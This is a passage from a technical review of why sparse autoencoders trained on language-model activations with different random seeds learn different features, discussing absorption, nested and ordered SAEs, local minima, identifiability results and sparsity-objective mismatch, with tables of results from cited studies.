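Zhang and colleagues did not compare seeds, but their analysis suggests that runs with different seeds might differ near the threshold. The two options are equally good only at the threshold. Well above or below it, one option is clearly better, so well-trained runs should agree.

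### Whether absorption makes seeds disagree

Absorption likewise gives little reason to expect different features from different seeds. If a parent feature and its one child each have a latent, every step towards full absorption lowers the L1 penalty, so all runs should end with the same pair of latents, though some might stop partway in a local minimum. Different solutions can tie in loss only if the parent has more children than the SAE has latents for them. One run might then have latents for "short" and "small" where another has "shirt" and "spoon".

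EleutherAI suggested in a blog post that seeds diverge when different absorptions lead to similar losses, and took the frequent unmatched latents as evidence of this. In their later paper, Paulo and Belrose argued that absorption is not the main cause. They compared how three changes affect absorption and the overlap between seeds. They wrote that absorption increases "when sparsity is decreased". Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with fewer active latents, so the two results agree only if "sparsity" here means L0, the number of active latents.

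| Change | Absorption | Overlap between seeds | As expected if absorption drives disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents in total | Rises | Falls | Yes |
| Fewer active latents (smaller $k$) | Rises | Rises | No |
| Longer training | Rises | Rises | No |

Two of the three trends are therefore the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The first trend is not fully reliable, because the effect of dictionary size on overlap varies between models and layers.

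This is good evidence that more absorption does not simply mean more disagreement. But disagreement should depend on how many absorptions are nearly tied, not on the total number. Longer training could complete the same absorptions in every run and so raise both absorption and overlap. A larger $k$ could also lower overlap for unrelated reasons, by more than any gain from reduced absorption. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they point out that the standard measure may not work on MLP outputs.

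The directions in the first table of this section suggest a more specific test for absorption, which is to check whether parent latents from different runs have matching decoders but different encoders. If two runs absorb different children into different latents, both parent latents still have the decoder direction $f_1$, but each encoder has to subtract a different set of children. If each run fully absorbs 20 children, with none in common, the cosine between the two parent encoders is only $1/21$, or about 0.05.

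In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, so latents that match on only one of the two cannot be very common there. Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs may be an exception, because far fewer of their latents counted as shared once the encoders had to match too. But many things besides absorption can make encoders differ, and real word features are not all at right angles.

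### SAEs with nesting built in

If runs disagree because the loss leaves the level of description open, an SAE that fixes the level should agree better across seeds. Matryoshka SAEs come close to this. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents into nested groups, for example the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to 65,536. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents, and the loss adds up the errors:

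$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Early latents have to be useful on their own, which favours general features, and later latents can be more specific.

This also discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", the first group can produce only $(1-\delta)f_1$, which leaves a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption adds $\delta^2$ to the error and reduces the L1 penalty by $\lambda\delta$ (if the loss counts the penalty once). The loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, so a small penalty causes only slight absorption.

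Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input. With 40 active latents on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. Their explained variance was only slightly lower, at 70% compared with 72%. In a separate test, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of Matryoshka decoder directions and 55% for BatchTopK, so nesting reduced the shared structure between latents but did not remove it.

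Other benchmarks suggest that nesting improves the latents. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries can separate concepts less well, but only in SAEs without a hierarchy. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data with known features, Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best although they reconstructed the data poorly. These results do not show that SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same latents, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents recur across runs.

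Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, did compare seeds. Their ordered SAE takes nesting to its limit by making every latent its own group, so that the first latent has to be the most useful alone, the first two the most useful pair, and so on. They tested it on synthetic data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time, and trained ten seeds of each type. The first two columns of results give average cosine similarities after Hungarian matching:

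| SAE | Agreement between seeds | Match with true features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

Matryoshka SAEs agreed slightly less across runs than ordinary ones, while ordered SAEs agreed more and came much closer to the true features. The features in this data differ only in frequency and do not nest, and the true dictionary is almost certainly the only one that fits exactly. Competing levels of description therefore can't explain why the ordinary runs disagreed. Since the ordered SAEs also had the lowest error, the other types had not reached the best dictionary, and ordering may have helped mainly by making training easier.

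The ordinary SAEs also agreed with one another more than with the true features, so different runs must have learned some of the same wrong directions. In a second synthetic experiment, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs had no advantage. When the features had similar frequencies, ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all matched the true features with a score of about 0.9.

On language models, ordering helped only some of the latents. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and nine seeds per type on Gemma 2 2B. The earliest latents agreed better across seeds in ordered SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement across all latents was lower. Compared with random-group Matryoshka SAEs, the advantage ended between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M it ended at about the first 128, and fixed-group Matryoshka SAEs agreed better than ordered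 ones. These experiments didn't include ordinary SAEs, so they don't show whether nesting itself improves agreement on a real model.

The later latents may have agreed poorly between seeds because training barely changed them. When Wang and colleagues gave two ordered SAEs the same starting weights but different training text, the trained dictionaries had an average similarity of about 0.8, with their latents in almost the same order. The later latents had moved little from their starting directions, so they would differ between seeds whatever the structure of the model's features.

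Undertrained latents also complicate a result that otherwise supports the prediction about size. Wang and colleagues stitched latents from 65,536-latent SAEs into 4,096-latent SAEs. About 74% of the stitched latents were novel for BatchTopK, 53% for random-group Matryoshka and 34% for ordered SAEs. We would expect this pattern if nesting makes small and large dictionaries describe the same levels. But stitching counts any latent that raises the error as a reconstruction latent rather than a novel one, and a latent that has learned nothing useful would also raise the error.

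## Local minima in training

If a model stores its features as sparse sums of fixed directions, the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapted gives conditions under which only one dictionary is best, apart from reordering. If two runs meet the conditions on the data and the SAE's settings but learn different dictionaries, at least one run must have stopped before reaching the best dictionary.

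### When there is only one best dictionary

For two TopK SAEs trained on the same data, Song and colleagues put the conditions in this form:

- Every input activates at most $k$ latents. TopK ensures this by design.
- The SAE has almost no reconstruction error on data that include a certain long list of sparse combinations.
- Encoding undoes decoding. If $A$ is the decoder, $E$ the encoder and $f$ any set of activations with at most $k$ above zero, then $E(Af) = f$.

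The last condition ensures that two different sets of activations never produce the same vector. If they did, the encoder could return only one of them, because it gives one output for each vector. Song and colleagues prove that this condition makes every set of $2k$ decoder directions linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

Real SAEs fall short on the second condition. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the list in the theorem contains

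$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

vectors, which is more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Reconstruction is also far from perfect. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs of that size leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an actual run on a language model, although runs could still agree without meeting its conditions.

Song and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data. They measured agreement between two dictionaries by the average absolute cosine after Hungarian matching, which they call PW-MCC:

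$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)} \rvert$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions of length 1, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. The same formula was used to compare a learned dictionary with the true one.

The data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time, and the SAEs had one latent per feature. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, and SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the L1 SAEs did little better than chance. Their score had reached 0.72 earlier in training and then fell, which suggests a problem with the objective more than a run stuck in a local minimum.

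The TopK result came from only 50,000 data points, while the theorem's list would need 940,800. During training, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) rose and fell with the match to the ground truth, so it was a fair guide to recovery in this setting.

Agreement between SAEs was a poorer guide to how well they had recovered the true features when they had the wrong number of latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against one another, because an SAE with spare latents can learn several versions of one feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose the right number of latents. Disagreement between SAEs trained on a real model may therefore come from the number of latents, even if the features are perfectly linear and training works well.

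*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a related theorem that allows for some reconstruction error. The theorem requires latents active on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, to be nearly orthogonal, and it requires varied combinations of latents. Two SAEs that meet these conditions must have similar dictionaries and activations, and the permitted difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Features crowded into one plane would violate the near-orthogonality condition.

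### How a run can get stuck

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the non-convex loss function, which has many local optima. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl. On the straight line between any two solutions, it never rises above the higher of their two losses.

An SAE's loss is non-convex because reordering the latents leaves the loss unchanged. Halfway between the parameters of a trained SAE and those of a reordered copy, every latent is an average of two unrelated ones, and reconstruction is poor. The loss would therefore be non-convex even if every run found the same features. Non-convexity allows runs to end at different solutions, but it doesn't show whether those solutions have equal loss, have nearly equal loss, or are poor minima.

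Tang and colleagues give an example of a poor local minimum with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. One latent fires for two perpendicular features, and the other is dead, meaning it never fires.

Suppose the working latent points at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature and fires with the best strength on each. Its squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on the first feature and $\cos^2\theta$ on the second, so the total is

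$$\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$$

at every angle between the two features. Tang and colleagues' solution is the case $\theta = 45°$. It is a true local minimum, because a single latent can't do better than 1 and small changes to the dead latent have no effect.

But this minimum is a flat valley that a run can escape at either end. Near $\theta = 0$, the working latent hardly fires on the second feature, so even a weak response from the dead latent would be enough for it to fire instead. The dead latent could then learn the second feature, and the loss could fall to 0. Training noise might move a run along the valley to that point.

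The valley is also flat only if both features matter equally. If the first is more common, the floor slopes towards it, and training can no longer settle at 45°. The lowest point with one working latent is at the end of the valley, where that latent has stopped firing on the rarer feature.

Similar features make a local minimum harder to escape. If their directions are only 60 degrees apart, a latent halfway between them has an error of $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$ on each, for a total of 0.5. Any other angle gives a higher total, so training can't leave this minimum by drifting through solutions with equal error.

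### What the theorem on partial minima covers

Tang and colleagues generalise the example to arrangements in which exactly one latent fires on each feature when that feature occurs alone, but at least one latent fires on several of them. They prove that any such arrangement contains a *partial minimum* with a loss above zero if an encoder can produce the arrangement and the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. They also link absorption to these partial minima.

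At a partial minimum, changing the encoder alone doesn't lower the loss as long as each latent keeps firing on the same features, and neither does changing the decoder alone, but changing both together might. A simple example is the loss $(1 - ed)^2$, where $e$ stands for the encoder and $d$ for the decoder. At $e = d = 0$ the loss is 1, and it stays at 1 if only one of them changes. If both rise to 0.1, it falls to about 0.98. Gradient descent would never move if it started exactly at zero, but it would escape if it started at almost any point nearby.

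The theorem shows that training could stop at many points, but it doesn't show that all of them are true local minima, or how often a run from random weights ends up at one.

The theorem also covers only arrangements with dead latents. If there are at least as many latents as features, each feature is represented by one latent, and one latent represents two features, then at least one latent represents no feature and is dead. Methods that revive dead latents should therefore help runs escape these local minima.

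To test this, Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one run, after 5,000 of the 30,000 steps, they began resetting dead latents to point towards activations the SAE reconstructed badly. That run ended with a lower loss than the run without resets, which therefore hadn't reached the best dictionary available. However, 30,000 steps is only about 120 million tokens, and the run without resets may have been improving slowly rather than stuck in a local minimum. Tang and colleagues also didn't test whether resetting latents makes SAEs trained from different seeds learn more similar features.

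Dead latents can't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. At $k = 64$, Lim and colleagues' SAEs had almost no dead latents, yet more than a third of their latents lacked a match in at least one of the other two runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive dead latents, but about 10% of their latents were still unstable. A real model may have more features than the SAE has latents. Latents could then share features without any being dead, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

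### Zero loss without the true features

Tang and colleagues also found that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero loss without learning any of those features. Better training can't resolve this, because such a solution has exactly the same loss as one that learns the features.

In a two-dimensional example, two features point along the horizontal and vertical axes, and the SAE has three latents, at −45, 45 and 135 degrees. Each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and a ReLU sets negative activations to zero. On the horizontal feature, the latents at −45 and 45 degrees both fire with strength 0.71, and their outputs sum to exactly that feature. The latents at 45 and 135 degrees reconstruct the vertical feature in the same way.

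Reconstruction is perfect, although no latent points along either feature. If the SAE may use two latents at a time, a loss that measures only reconstruction error would be no lower if the latents matched the true features. A sparsity penalty would favour the true features, because they need only one active latent.

Tang and colleagues then built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic data set that follows the assumption of linear features exactly. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features active on each input. Their theorems assume that features almost never occur together, so this data set falls outside them. They used SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent's encoder direction was above 0.95.

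TopK SAEs recovered about 85% of the features. The mean cosine between a feature and its best latent was 0.983, so the unrecovered 15% must have averaged about 0.89 or more. The SAEs had therefore found most of the unrecovered features too, but imprecisely. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none of the features, and their mean cosines were 0.21 and 0.24.

To reduce the ambiguity, Tang and colleagues proposed *feature anchoring*, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known features. Anchoring raised recovery of the remaining features to about 88% for TopK SAEs and from 85% to 89% for BatchTopK. The gain is small, and its cause is unclear because anchoring both removes some ties in the loss and gives training a better direction to follow. In a language model the true features are unknown, so researchers would need to anchor to substitutes, such as the average activation for a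 labelled category.

### Training for longer

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main GPT-2 set-up, with runs that differed only in their starting weights. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off near 8%, which suggests that unfinished training is not the only reason runs disagree.

Most of the benefit came early, since the unstable share was already about 10% at one billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly, so some latents of intermediate stability were still becoming stable. Song and colleagues also found that agreement rose during training on Pythia-160M for all seven types of SAE they tested, and it was still rising for BatchTopK when training ended.

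Unfinished training explains part of the disagreement but probably not the last 8%. Longer training resolves neither exact ties nor poor minima, so either could cause this plateau. Near ties could also contribute if the difference in loss is too small to matter in practice.

### Starting from the same place

The effect of the starting weights is clearest in archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 and tested with identical starting decoders. Each decoder direction in these SAEs is a weighted average of fixed cluster centres, plus a small correction.

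In their study of archetypal SAEs, Brzozowski and Chung distinguish *stability*, meaning that runs agree at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, meaning that runs with different starting points become more similar during training. Only stabilisation shows that the data are moving the runs towards a common dictionary. Archetypal SAEs stabilise, but more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung also tested whether the averaging constraint was needed for the agreement that Fel and colleagues had found. They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with random starting weights, a full archetypal SAE, and an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres but was free to move away from them. The table gives the average cosine between matched latents and $R^2$, a measure of reconstruction quality:

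| SAE | Pythia-160M: agreement | Pythia-160M: $R^2$ | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.80 | 0.937 | 0.57 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.83 | 0.758 | 0.76 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.89 | 0.914 | 0.93 | 0.570 |

DINOv2 is an image model. On both models, ordinary SAEs with a shared starting point agreed most, so the agreement came from the starting point, and the constraint reduced it.

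In the same experiment, ordinary SAEs trained on Pythia from the cluster centres agreed with each other more than those with random starts, but reconstructed the activations less well. Both groups had the same architecture and data, so the starting weights affected how good the final dictionary was as well as which dictionary the run learned. The runs from the cluster centres had evidently not reached the best dictionary. They may have been in a poor minimum or may have needed more training, and Brzozowski and Chung tested only one set of training settings.

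### Linking the encoder to the decoder

If ordinary training stops short of the best dictionary, a better training method should lower the loss and might also lead different runs to learn more similar features. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a small change that appears to do both.

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ can diverge. Brzozowski and Chung measure their alignment by the dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$. Ignoring biases, a value of 1 means that when the input is the latent's decoder direction, the latent fires with strength 1 and reproduces the input exactly. In public SAEs for several models, many latents had a value near 1, but a substantial group was near 0.

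Aligned training fixes the value at 1 for every latent. The optimiser adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the SAE computes the encoder direction from it:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $d_i$ gives $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$, whatever the value of $a_i$.

On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, aligned training increased agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also improved reconstruction in most settings and left almost no dead latents. The drop in dead latents may explain some of the increased agreement, since the score averages over the whole dictionary.

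The better reconstruction is evidence that ordinary training settles on worse solutions than it could reach. An aligned SAE is an ordinary SAE whose weights satisfy the constraint, so an ordinary run could in principle reach the same dictionary with the same loss. If it ends with worse reconstruction at the same sparsity, it has missed a better solution.

This doesn't show that the ordinary run was trapped, because aligned training might just be faster and most of the experiments used only 50 million tokens. The advantage in reconstruction remained at 500 million tokens, but Brzozowski and Chung report the comparison between seeds only for the shorter runs.

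They argue instead that ordinary SAEs have many equally good solutions because the encoder can rotate relative to the decoder, and that the constraint increases agreement by removing this freedom. But the constraint fixes only one number per latent, and each encoder direction on Gemma 2 2B has 2,304. It can't remove many exact ties between solutions, so it more likely works mainly by changing the path that training takes.

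### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from latents that recur across runs. They collected the decoder directions from several SAEs and removed near-duplicates, which were directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already kept. They then counted how often each remaining direction recurred across the runs, used the 16,384 most common ones to initialize a new SAE, and trained it for about two million tokens.

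The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least common directions did much worse, even worse than one trained from random weights for the same time. The method didn't need all 96 runs, since common directions already dominated the dictionary with a modest number of them. On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary SAE on two tests and slightly lower on two others.

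Some dictionaries with few unstable latents reconstruct GPT-2's activations about as well as the dictionaries that ordinary runs find. This looks more like a case of different solutions with nearly equal loss than of runs stuck in a poor minimum. If ordinary runs were stuck far above the best loss, a dictionary made from the latents they share might have done clearly better, but it only did about as well.

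Gerasimov and colleagues chose the latents because they recur, which partly explains the low share of unstable ones. Pooling two separate groups of runs and comparing the resulting dictionaries would be a stronger test. The result also depends on having several trained SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that it doesn't show a single run could be as stable without losing reconstruction quality.

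### Whether disagreeing runs also differ in loss

Comparing the final losses of runs that disagree would test this explanation directly. Runs with clearly higher losses than the others would have missed a better dictionary. If all the losses were nearly equal, ties between equally good dictionaries would be more likely, although different poor minima can also have similar losses. Paulo and Belrose don't make this comparison in the main text of their 2025 paper. Brzozowski and Chung write that different seeds fall into "multiple basins of equal loss", but they don't measure those losses.

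Plascencia's 200 runs on synthetic data, none of which recovered the true dictionary, do allow such a comparison. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and the SAEs used an L1 penalty. In each of the ten settings, the 20 runs ended with losses that agreed to three decimal places. In one setting, Plascencia doubled the training time and the match to the true features barely changed. A further 3,300 runs with a more usual training method covered all 165 planned settings, and none succeeded. (A third of these runs had too few latents to succeed.)

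If some of the 20 runs had found good minima and others bad ones, their losses should have varied more. But Plascencia doesn't report how similar the 20 dictionaries were, so the runs may have found different dictionaries with equal losses or nearly the same wrong one. The true dictionary also might not have given a lower loss, because an SAE's encoder computes all its activations in one simple step, which may not be enough to find the right ones when several features overlap. Plascencia therefore doesn't conclude that training missed the global minimum.

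Comparisons between training methods give indirect evidence, and they show no consistent link between better reconstruction and closer agreement:

| Change | Activations | Reconstruction | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | Gemma 2 2B | Better | Higher |
| Start from shared cluster centres | Pythia-160M | Worse | Higher |
| Pooled latents | GPT-2 | About the same | Higher |
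| More powerful encoder | Synthetic | Much better | Higher |
| More powerful encoder | Pythia-160M | Better | Lower |

The last two rows come from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Its more powerful encoder estimates the activations, then refines the estimate over several steps to account for overlap between latents. On synthetic data with 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions, this encoder cut the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the average cosine between matched latents from 0.933 to 0.999. So when the features are linear, removing the encoder's limitations can make runs agree almost perfectly.

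On Pythia-160M, the same change cut the error from 0.179 to 0.148 but lowered agreement from 0.858 to 0.797. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, because the encoder can produce better reconstructions. That is possible, since a more complex encoder may be harder to train. But if Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, there may be no single best dictionary, and a more flexible encoder could make even more dictionaries work equally well.

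## Mismatch between the sparsity objective and the model's structure

A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. The model learns to predict text, which does not require its activations to have that structure. If they have a different one, even the dictionary with the lowest loss will not match the model's features, so better training cannot recover them.

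This kind of mismatch explains disagreement between seeds only if several dictionaries are about equally good under the objective. If the single best dictionary does not match the model's structure, every well-trained run makes the same error. Much of the evidence for a mismatch concerns this second case.

### An error that every run shares

Suppose a model stores sentiment along one direction, with positive values for praise and negative values for criticism. Most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so the best dictionary has two latents that point in opposite directions, one for praise and one for criticism. Every run should find these same two latents rather than the single feature that the model uses.

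Dorrell proves this for data that vary along a single line and an SAE with an L1 penalty. Two latents are enough to reach the lowest possible loss, however many are available. If the penalty is small, they divide the line at the data's median. A quantity that sits at its lowest value on more than half of all inputs needs only one latent. Extra latents can share the reconstruction in many ways without changing the loss, but they all point in one of the same two directions, so comparing decoders would show perfect agreement.

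Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found opposite pairs like these in SAEs for Gemma 2, among latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative activations. Since the model was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the pairing comes from the SAE's ban on negative activations.

### Why an L1 penalty rules out nested features

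Nested features are another case where the best dictionary differs from the model's features. Dorrell studies an idealised L1 SAE that has no encoder and uses the best possible activations for every input. If some small change would always lower the loss of a certain kind of dictionary, no dictionary of that kind can be a minimum.

For two latents, the resulting condition is that while one is silent, the other must still fire strongly enough on some input. An exchange between a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent shows why:

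1. Add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" decoder direction. On every input, lower the "dog" activation by $\varepsilon$ times the "labrador" activation. The reconstruction stays the same.
2. If the average "labrador" activation is $\bar z_j$, the average "dog" activation falls by $\varepsilon \bar z_j$.
3. The "labrador" decoder direction is now slightly too long if the two directions are at an angle $\theta$ of less than 90 degrees. Restoring its length to 1 raises the average "labrador" activation by about $\varepsilon \bar z_j \cos\theta$. The net saving is $\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)\bar z_j$.
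4. But the "dog" activation can't go below zero. If "labrador" ever fires while "dog" is silent, the SAE has to raise the "dog" activation by a constant on all inputs, which the decoder bias can cancel. The constant is $\varepsilon$ times the strongest "labrador" activation that occurs while "dog" is silent.

The exchange fails to lower the loss only if the constant costs at least as much as the exchange saves. With $d$ for "dog", $j$ for "labrador" and $z^{(i)}$ for an activation on input $i$, this means

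$$\max_{i:\ z_d^{(i)}=0} z_j^{(i)} \;\ge\; (1-\cos\theta_{dj})\,\bar z_j$$

If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, the left side is zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta_{dj}=1$, which would make the two directions identical. So two distinct latents can't be nested in this strict sense, even if the model's own features are. (The exchange can also run in the opposite direction, which rules out some closely aligned latents that are never silent together.)

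The full condition covers all the other latents at once. Let $u_j$ be latent $j$'s activation divided by its average. Then

$$\big(1-\cos\theta_{dj}\big)_{j} \in \operatorname{conv}\big\{u^{(i)} : z_d^{(i)}=0\big\}$$

where conv stands for all the weighted averages of the listed points. Latents that never fire together pass easily. Dorrell proves that they always pass if their directions are perpendicular and all of them are sometimes silent at once. Absorption produces latents of this kind by turning "dog" into "any dog that has no latent of its own".

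A related problem arises when the dictionary leaves out a feature. If it has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent tilts towards the missing "labrador" direction. Two runs with latents for different breeds would therefore have slightly different "dog" latents. But the tilt is usually small. If a tenth of dogs are labradors and the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the tilted direction still has a cosine of about 0.99 with the original, so the latents would easily match.

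### The check on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a public L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On about 65,000 tokens of web text, roughly 3,700 latents fired more than 0.5% of the time, and none of their approximately 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, still with no violations. A more limited search of sets of up to 100 latents found no violations either.

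Pairs of latents can fail this test. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from layer 4, 146 pairs broke the condition, and 22 did at layer 6. Violations also appeared on French, German and code. For example, a latent that responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely on French text that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fired only when the first one did.

Still, the test is easy to pass. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens, always with the same strength, fires at 200 times its average over all tokens. The condition never requires more than twice that average, because $1-\cos\theta$ is at most 2. One token on which "labrador" fires and "dog" doesn't would therefore be enough, so in practice the pairwise test detects little except strict nesting.

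Satisfying the condition also doesn't show that a dictionary is the best one, because every local minimum of the idealised problem satisfies it, including the poor ones. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a mismatch from a training run that got stuck in a poor minimum. It doesn't show whether the SAE rearranged nested features in GPT-2 or whether GPT-2 had no strictly nested features to begin with.

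The test also misses many of the latents that matter most for seed dependence. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment on GPT-2, the average unstable latent fired on 0.18% of tokens, below even the lower cutoff. The condition limits which dictionaries can be minima but doesn't determine how many minima there are. For a parent with a single child, it points to an error that all runs would share.

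### What happens with unlimited latents

A shared error is easiest to tell from a real disagreement when an SAE has as many latents as it could use. Dorrell rewrites the L1 problem in terms of how similar the latent activations are on each pair of inputs. Reordering the latents doesn't change these similarities, so all reorderings of a dictionary count as one solution. With $N$ inputs and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, the rewritten problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

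Even without poor minima, the best dictionary under the sparsity objective isn't a list of the model's features. Suppose an input uses two latents at right angles, each with strength 1. Their sum has length 1.41, so a single latent in the direction of that sum can reproduce the input with a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2. If spare latents are available, this replacement always lowers the L1 penalty.

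The best dictionary therefore uses at most one direction on each input. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder bias. The bias settles near the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. Inputs very close to the bias need no latent. When Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents for cross-shaped data, it used only four, one for each arm.

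Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. The nine coloured shapes lie on nine different rays, so the best dictionary has one direction for each combination, such as "blue square", and none for "blue" or "square" alone. If the model builds its activations from separate colour and shape features, every run will find the same nine directions and miss all six of those features.

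Real SAEs are far from this limit. Guaranteeing convexity for a billion training tokens would require about $5\times10^{17}$ latents. The number actually needed may be much smaller, since it depends on the number of rays, and the ICML 2026 version of Dorrell's paper emphasises that larger SAEs can eventually stop splitting their latents. But that happens only once the length of every reconstruction error is at most the penalty weight $\lambda$. For the GPT-2 SAE, $\lambda$ was about 2.3, while the errors had a standard deviation of about 3 along their direction of greatest variation alone.

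An SAE of realistic size has to leave out most of these rays or group them together, and there may be many almost equally good ways to do so. The mismatch could then cause SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different features, although SAEs of unlimited size would learn the same ones.

### How stability varies with the sparsity rule

If the objective leaves the choice open, changing the sparsity rule should change how often runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents:

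| SAE type | Active latents (L0) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
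| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$.

Among the TopK SAEs, those with more active latents reconstructed better but were less stable. Other rows of the table show that greater stability doesn't always require worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained exactly as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents reconstructed almost as well as TopK with 32 and was far more stable. It also had nearly three times as many active latents as that TopK SAE, so a high L0 doesn't always reduce stability.

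One likely reason is that an L1 penalty favors the solution with less total activation when two solutions are equally good under TopK. In Tang and colleagues' example, three diagonal latents reconstruct two perpendicular features as well as the true features would, but with more total activation.

Breaking the tie gives the right answer in this example, but when features are nested, the same preference for less total activation causes absorption. L1 SAEs can therefore be stable whether they learn the correct features or share the same errors.

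The lower explained variance of the L1 SAEs is similarly hard to interpret, because the L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, which hurts reconstruction even when the directions are right. The table shows that the L1 SAEs as trained reconstruct less accurately, but not that their dictionaries are worse lists of features.

JumpReLU's advantage over TopK is also smaller when measured by the share of stable latents instead of unstable ones. With 93 active latents, 60% of JumpReLU's latents were stable, compared with 50% of TopK's at the same explained variance. More than a third of JumpReLU's latents were neither stable nor unstable.

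Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the loss measures reconstruction error. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions along which activations vary little. They gradually increased the weight on those directions, using

$$r^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

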